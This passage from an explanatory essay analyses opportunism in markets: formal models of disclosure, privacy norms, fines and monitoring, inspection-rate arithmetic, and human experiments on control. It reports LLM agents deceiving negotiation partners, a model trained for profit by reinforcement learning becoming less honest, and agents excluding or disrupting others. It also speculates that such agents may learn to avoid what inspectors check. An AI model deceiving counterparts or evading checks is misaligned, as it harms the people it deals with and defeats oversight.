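| *Used Car Salesbots?* | varied by scenario, for example a modest profit | attempted deceit that did not pay |
| Drones | the team's score, then their own | opportunism, compared with a truthful report |
| Shared computer | their own profit | open exclusion, and sometimes disruption for its own sake |

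Some markets would give dishonest agents more scope than any of these. A car owner may be unable to tell, even after the repair, whether the old part needed replacing, so neither complaints nor experience will reliably expose a cheat. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for them with GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the customers.

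### Training for profit

Training, like an instruction to make money, can give an agent a motive to cheat. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's financial gain from the negotiation, and it neither favoured nor penalized lies.

Across several training set-ups, the trained agents got better deals and became less honest. Their dishonesty is more worrying than that of the untrained models, whose deceit earned them nothing. The economic models predict this behaviour for an agent whose payoff includes no bonus for honesty.

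Training the buyer and the seller together made them more aggressive. The seller gained more than the buyer, and their total gain from trade fell below that of the untrained agents. Every completed trade in this experiment yields the whole surplus, however the two split it, so the total must have fallen because more negotiations ended without a deal.

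## Whether disclosure, monitoring, sanctions or shared values prevent opportunism

In Luo's model, opportunism requires both ability and desire, and a designer can try to remove either. Telling the buyer that an item is cracked removes the ability, because the seller no longer knows more than the buyer. A fine is meant to remove the desire. Luo counts either remedy as successful if it leaves the seller with no action that is both rational and opportunistic. Giving the two parties the same values goes further, since neither could then gain at the other's expense.

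### Telling the buyer

Luo, Knobbout and Meyer (2018), in *Eliminating Opportunism using an Epistemic Mechanism*, model disclosure as a "revealing update". The system, for example the operator of a market, tells one agent whether a certain sentence is true. The cup and the money stay where they are, and only what that agent can rule out changes:

```
reveal(φ) to agent j

afterwards, j cannot tell state s from state s′  if and only if
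    j could not tell them apart before, and
    φ has the same truth value in both
```

At the stall, the buyer could not tell the state with a cracked cup from the state with a sound one. If the market reveals whether the cup is cracked, the buyer can tell the two states apart and so knows about the crack. The buyer also knows that selling a cracked cup would help the seller and hurt the buyer. The sale is no longer opportunistic because the asymmetry in knowledge is gone.

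This works only if the buyer already knows that the crack means a loss. If the buyer doesn't know what cracked cups are worth, the market would have to reveal that too. In general, revealing a true sentence ξ ends the asymmetry if the buyer already knows that ξ implies a gain for the seller and a loss for the buyer.

Luo and colleagues also state that an agent always knows a true sentence once the system has revealed it. This holds for facts about the cup but fails for some sentences about the agent's own ignorance. For example, "The cup is cracked and you do not know it" may be true when the market reveals it, but it becomes false once the buyer hears it.

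A bigger limitation is that disclosure doesn't change the seller's rational alternatives, as Luo and colleagues prove. A seller who wanted to sell the cracked cup still wants to, so the buyer has to refuse it. A buyer who can't get another cup may take it anyway, and the sale then doesn't count as opportunistic, because the buyer knew about the crack. The formal model doesn't include refusal, since the seller alone performs "sell", so disclosure in the model changes how the sale is classified but not its outcome. In a real market, disclosure protects buyers who can go elsewhere, but it doesn't help the supplier in the hold-up example, who knew everything and had no alternative.

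Under the definition, a market can also eliminate opportunism without protecting every buyer. Suppose the market tells a randomly chosen half of the buyers about the crack, and the seller cannot find out which half. The seller then never knows that a particular buyer is unaware of the crack, so no sale counts as opportunistic, even though the buyers who were told nothing lose as much as before.

### Disclosure and privacy

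Sellers may be entitled to keep some facts to themselves, such as what they paid for the cup. Luo and colleagues call a rule that protects such a fact a privacy norm. It requires the knowledge asymmetry about that fact to continue. Their condition for a disclosure that stops opportunism and respects the norm has two parts:

```
the buyer knows           ξ → (the seller gains and the buyer loses)
the buyer does not know   ξ → γ

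ξ   the true sentence that the market reveals
γ   the fact that the seller may keep private
```

Most buyers cannot work out what the seller paid for a cup from knowing that it is cracked, so the market can tell them about the crack and still keep that price secret. But if a buyer knows that the pottery charges stallholders one euro for a cracked cup and four for a sound one, telling that buyer about the crack also reveals what the seller paid.

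Luo and colleagues conclude that no revealing update can then both prevent opportunism and keep the privacy norm, so the market has to drop the norm. This is right for the buyer just described, but not in every case where one sentence gives the secret away. Suppose the one-euro price applies only to cups with a crack in the base, and a crack in the side would make a cup leak just as badly. Revealing that the cup leaks then doesn't give away the price, although revealing that the base is cracked does.

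The disclosure that reveals the least is "this sale would help the seller and hurt you". It keeps the secret as long as the buyer considers at least one state possible in which that sentence is true and the secret fact is false. If there is no such state, no suitable sentence exists, because a buyer who learns about the gain and the loss can work out the secret too.

Like Luo's theorem about when opportunism is likely, the condition for respecting privacy fails to account for what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge. Suppose the buyer has not read the pottery's price list, but the seller cannot tell whether they have. Hearing about the crack then tells the buyer nothing about the price. But the seller can no longer be sure that the price is still secret, and the norm requires the seller to know that it is.

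The market's operator also has to decide what to reveal without knowing what each buyer cares about. Luo and colleagues suggest sending the buyer a 3D scan of the cup, which would be useful whether the buyer wants to drink from it or display it. This is sensible, but a scan contains far more information than one sentence, so it is more likely to reveal something private.

### Whose word to trust

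A revealing update is always true and the buyer always believes it, but sellers cannot offer such an update. Hammond and colleagues point out that selfish agents have reason to protect information because it is a strategic asset. Even when a seller wants the buyer to know the condition of the goods, the buyer cannot assume that the seller's report is true.

In the earlier market with 50 sound cups and 50 broken ones, no sound cup sold. A trusted inspector can solve this by certifying the sound cups. A buyer would pay up to 10 for a cup that was certainly sound, and its owner would accept 6, so a certificate is worth buying if it costs less than 4. Once every sound cup has one, buyers can infer that the rest are broken. If certificates cost 1 each, certifying all the sound cups costs 50 and recovers a gain of 200.

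Disclosure can also help the wrong party. In the small negotiation experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, the supplier did best when it could anchor the bargaining on the purchaser's limit, the kind of fact a privacy norm would protect.

In the larger *Used Car Salesbots?* experiment, disclosing the other side's price limit to the uninformed side reduced that side's share of the surplus in all five models, whether it was the buyer or the seller, apparently because the information made it more accommodating. Disclosing a hidden defect is different. A buyer who learns that a cup is cracked avoids paying ten euros for something useless, and a buyer who doesn't know about the crack can't make up for that by bargaining hard.

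### Fines under a strict ranking

Luo models a sanction as a norm with two parts, a condition and a set of facts that become true wherever the condition holds. In the cup example, the condition is that the seller has the money and the buyer has a cracked cup, and the added fact is a fine. The seller can sell the cup silently or keep it:

| After | No fine | Money | Good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
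| Silent sale | false | true | false |
| Keeping the cup | true | false | true |

Sellers with different rankings respond differently:

| Seller's ranking, most important first | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Money, no fine, reputation | sells | sells |
| No fine, money, reputation | sells | keeps the cup |
| Reputation, money, no fine | keeps the cup | keeps the cup |

The norm changes only the second seller's choice. Under a strict ranking, a fine deters a seller who wants the money only if the seller ranks avoiding the fine above having the money. The size of the fine does not matter, because "no fine" is equally false after a fine of one euro and a fine of a thousand. A modeller could make the size matter by using a different value, such as "I have ten euros left after paying any fine". A large enough fine would then cancel the gain. But the norm only adds facts and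 never takes money away, so the modeller has to build the fine's effect into the value.

Because the designer does not know a seller's ranking, the sanction has to work for every ranking the seller might have. Luo also warns that a sanction can turn a harmless act into an opportunistic one. Sanctions in the thesis may be rewards. Suppose the market gives a badge to sellers whose customers return nothing. A seller who has already been paid and discovers a crack after the sale can now gain by staying silent until the refund deadline passes.

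The update contains a mistake. To make sure that agents know about the fine, Luo adds it to every state where the condition holds and to every state that some agent cannot tell apart from one of those. After the sale, the buyer still cannot tell a cracked cup from a sound one, so the norm, read literally, also fines the sale of sound cups. A seller who ranks avoiding fines first would then stop selling altogether. Luo's example does not show this problem because it considers only what the seller knows. Adding the fine only where the condition holds fixes the mistake, and the seller still knows when to expect a fine because the seller knows whether the cup is cracked.

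### Fines and the chance of getting caught

In Luo's model, the fine applies whenever the condition holds. One could try to represent the chance of escape by adding a second possible state, in which no inspector is watching, and fining only the sales that an inspector sees. The seller cannot tell which state is the real one. With the update as Luo defines it, the unwatched sale is fined too, so escape is impossible. With the repair, an unwatched sale brings money and no fine, which is better than keeping the cup, so keeping the cup does not dominate selling it. The silent sale therefore remains a rational alternative even if inspectors miss only one sale in a million.

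The usual calculation in economics avoids both extremes because it uses amounts and probabilities. Suppose a seller gains 4 by cheating unseen, and an inspector who catches the seller cancels that gain and imposes a fine of 12. If inspectors check a share p of sales, cheating earns on average

```
(1 − p) × 4  −  p × 12  =  4 − 16p

which is zero or less if  p ≥ 1/4
```

Cheating stops paying once inspectors check a quarter of all sales. If the seller could keep the 4 and pay the fine out of it, they would have to check a third. In general, for a gain g that the seller forfeits when caught and a fine f, the necessary share is g / (g + f):

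| Fine | Share of sales to inspect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 1/4 |
| 36 | 1/10 |
| 396 | 1/100 |

If a customer finds a defect the seller hid and stops buying, the lost business punishes the seller as a fine would. Repeated dealings therefore keep sellers honest without an inspector.

In the table, the market commits to a rate of inspection. If inspectors instead decide case by case whether a check is worthwhile, some cheating survives. Suppose a check costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 5 to the market. Inspectors then have no reason to check when fewer than one seller in five cheats, but once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, a fifth of sellers cheat and inspectors check a quarter of sales. Raising the fine to 36 would reduce the share of sales checked to a tenth, but a fifth of sellers would still cheat. To eliminate cheating, the market has to keep paying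 for inspections even when they find none.

### Identifying the act

Inspectors rarely see the act itself. In *Towards a Framework for Detecting Opportunism in Multi-Agent Systems*, Luo, Meyer and Knobbout consider a monitor that can check only what is true before and after an action. They show that the monitor can identify a forbidden action if and only if those facts fit no other action available at the time. Luo's thesis illustrates this with the broken cup. A monitor that finds only that the cup has passed from seller to buyer cannot distinguish a sale from a gift, but it can do so if it also finds that the seller now has money and did not have it before.

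Each extra fact takes effort to check, and the most important one may take the most. The sale of a cracked cup looks the same as the sale of a sound one, so the monitor also has to establish that this cup was cracked. Luo's example takes that for granted, but at a real stall only the seller knows about the crack.

When the facts fit more than one action, the monitor will sometimes accuse honest sellers, which is a reason not to rely on huge fines and rare checks. Suppose inspections wrongly find one in ten honest sellers guilty. With a fine of 12 and a quarter of sales inspected, an honest seller loses an average of 30 cents per sale. With a fine of 396 and one sale in a hundred inspected, the average loss is about 40 cents, but it comes from rare, undeserved fines of 396.

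### How people respond to control

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a field experiment at telephone call centres to test the economic theory that employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The researchers varied how closely the employer monitored employees and observed how opportunism responded. A significant fraction of employees behaved as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them.

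Employees whose conduct does not change with monitoring may never cheat or may always cheat, and extra monitoring is wasted on both. The mix of employees is still a reason not to rely on a single inspection rate derived from money alone, such as the quarter calculated above. A seller who values honesty at 1 has a net gain from cheating of 3 − 16p, so inspecting three sales in sixteen is enough.

Control may also reduce that honesty. Suppose inspectors check a fifth of all sales, which is enough to deter this seller. If the seller resents the inspections and stops caring about honesty, the necessary rate rises to a quarter, so checking a fifth no longer prevents cheating. This example illustrates Ghoshal and Moran's claim that controls cause the opportunism they are meant to prevent.

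*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which one person, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal. The principal could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of these agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

The principal's payoff did not steadily rise or fall as control tightened. Suppose an agent would do 20 units of work if left alone, but does only the minimum if the principal sets one. The principal then loses 15 units with a minimum of 5, loses 5 with a minimum of 15, and gains 10 with a minimum of 30. Weak control can therefore leave the principal worse off than no control, while strict control can be better than either.

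*Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld 2004), an earlier version of the study, reports that most principals chose not to impose a minimum on the agent's work, and that they got more work on average than those who did. A principal who expected only opportunism would have done better to impose a minimum, so most principals evidently did not expect agents to be purely opportunistic.

The size of this hidden cost is in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the treatments with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 students in all. Their results largely conflict with the original ones. They mostly found hidden costs, but these were too small to sustain much trust between principals and agents. If the costs are small, even a weak minimum may be worth imposing. The safest reading is that control offends some people, and that how many it offends and how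 much less they then do vary a lot between groups.

These studies concern people, and software agents may not respond in the same way. The experiments with AI agents described earlier varied what the agents knew and what they were told to pursue. None imposed a fine or an audit, so they provide little evidence about deterrence. An agent trained only for profit should respond to a fine that reduces its reward, as a rational cheater does, but it may also learn to avoid whatever the inspector checks.

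### Giving both parties the same aim

If two agents have compatible value systems, a designer does not need disclosure, monitoring or sanctions to prevent opportunism between them. But this guarantee covers only one action at a time, and it assumes the agents already have such values without giving a method for producing them.

A designer who writes the agents' instructions seems better placed to give them shared values, but a small mistake can undo the guarantee against opportunism. The two drones in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* had conflicting aims only because their second instruction was to maximize their own scores. Deleting it would make the two value systems identical, so no report could be opportunistic in Luo's sense. Reports could still be false, because a drone that values only the team's total has no reason to be accurate when a false report leaves that total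 unchanged.

In a weighted model, people can share each other's values in part. If a seller counts each euro that the buyer loses as a loss of w euros to the seller, then cheating pays only if

```
seller's gain  >  w × buyer's loss
```

In one version of Gneezy's lying game, a lie earned the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, so a sender who valued the receiver's money one tenth as much as their own would gain nothing by lying. In another version, the lie earned $1 and cost $1, so the sender would have to value the receiver's money as much as their own. A little concern for others can therefore prevent the most wasteful cheating, but it does much less to prevent cheating that only moves money from one person to another.

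The way employers pay workers can align their interests or set them against each other. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment with more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Compared with a fixed wage, pay based on relative performance raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Under such a contract, workers can earn more when their colleagues do worse. In the inspection formula, this contract increases the gain from cheating, so an employer who adopts it needs more inspections or larger fines to maintain the same level of honesty. The study was designed to test whether bonuses could curb such misbehaviour in place of monitoring and punishment, which can themselves lower productivity and morale.
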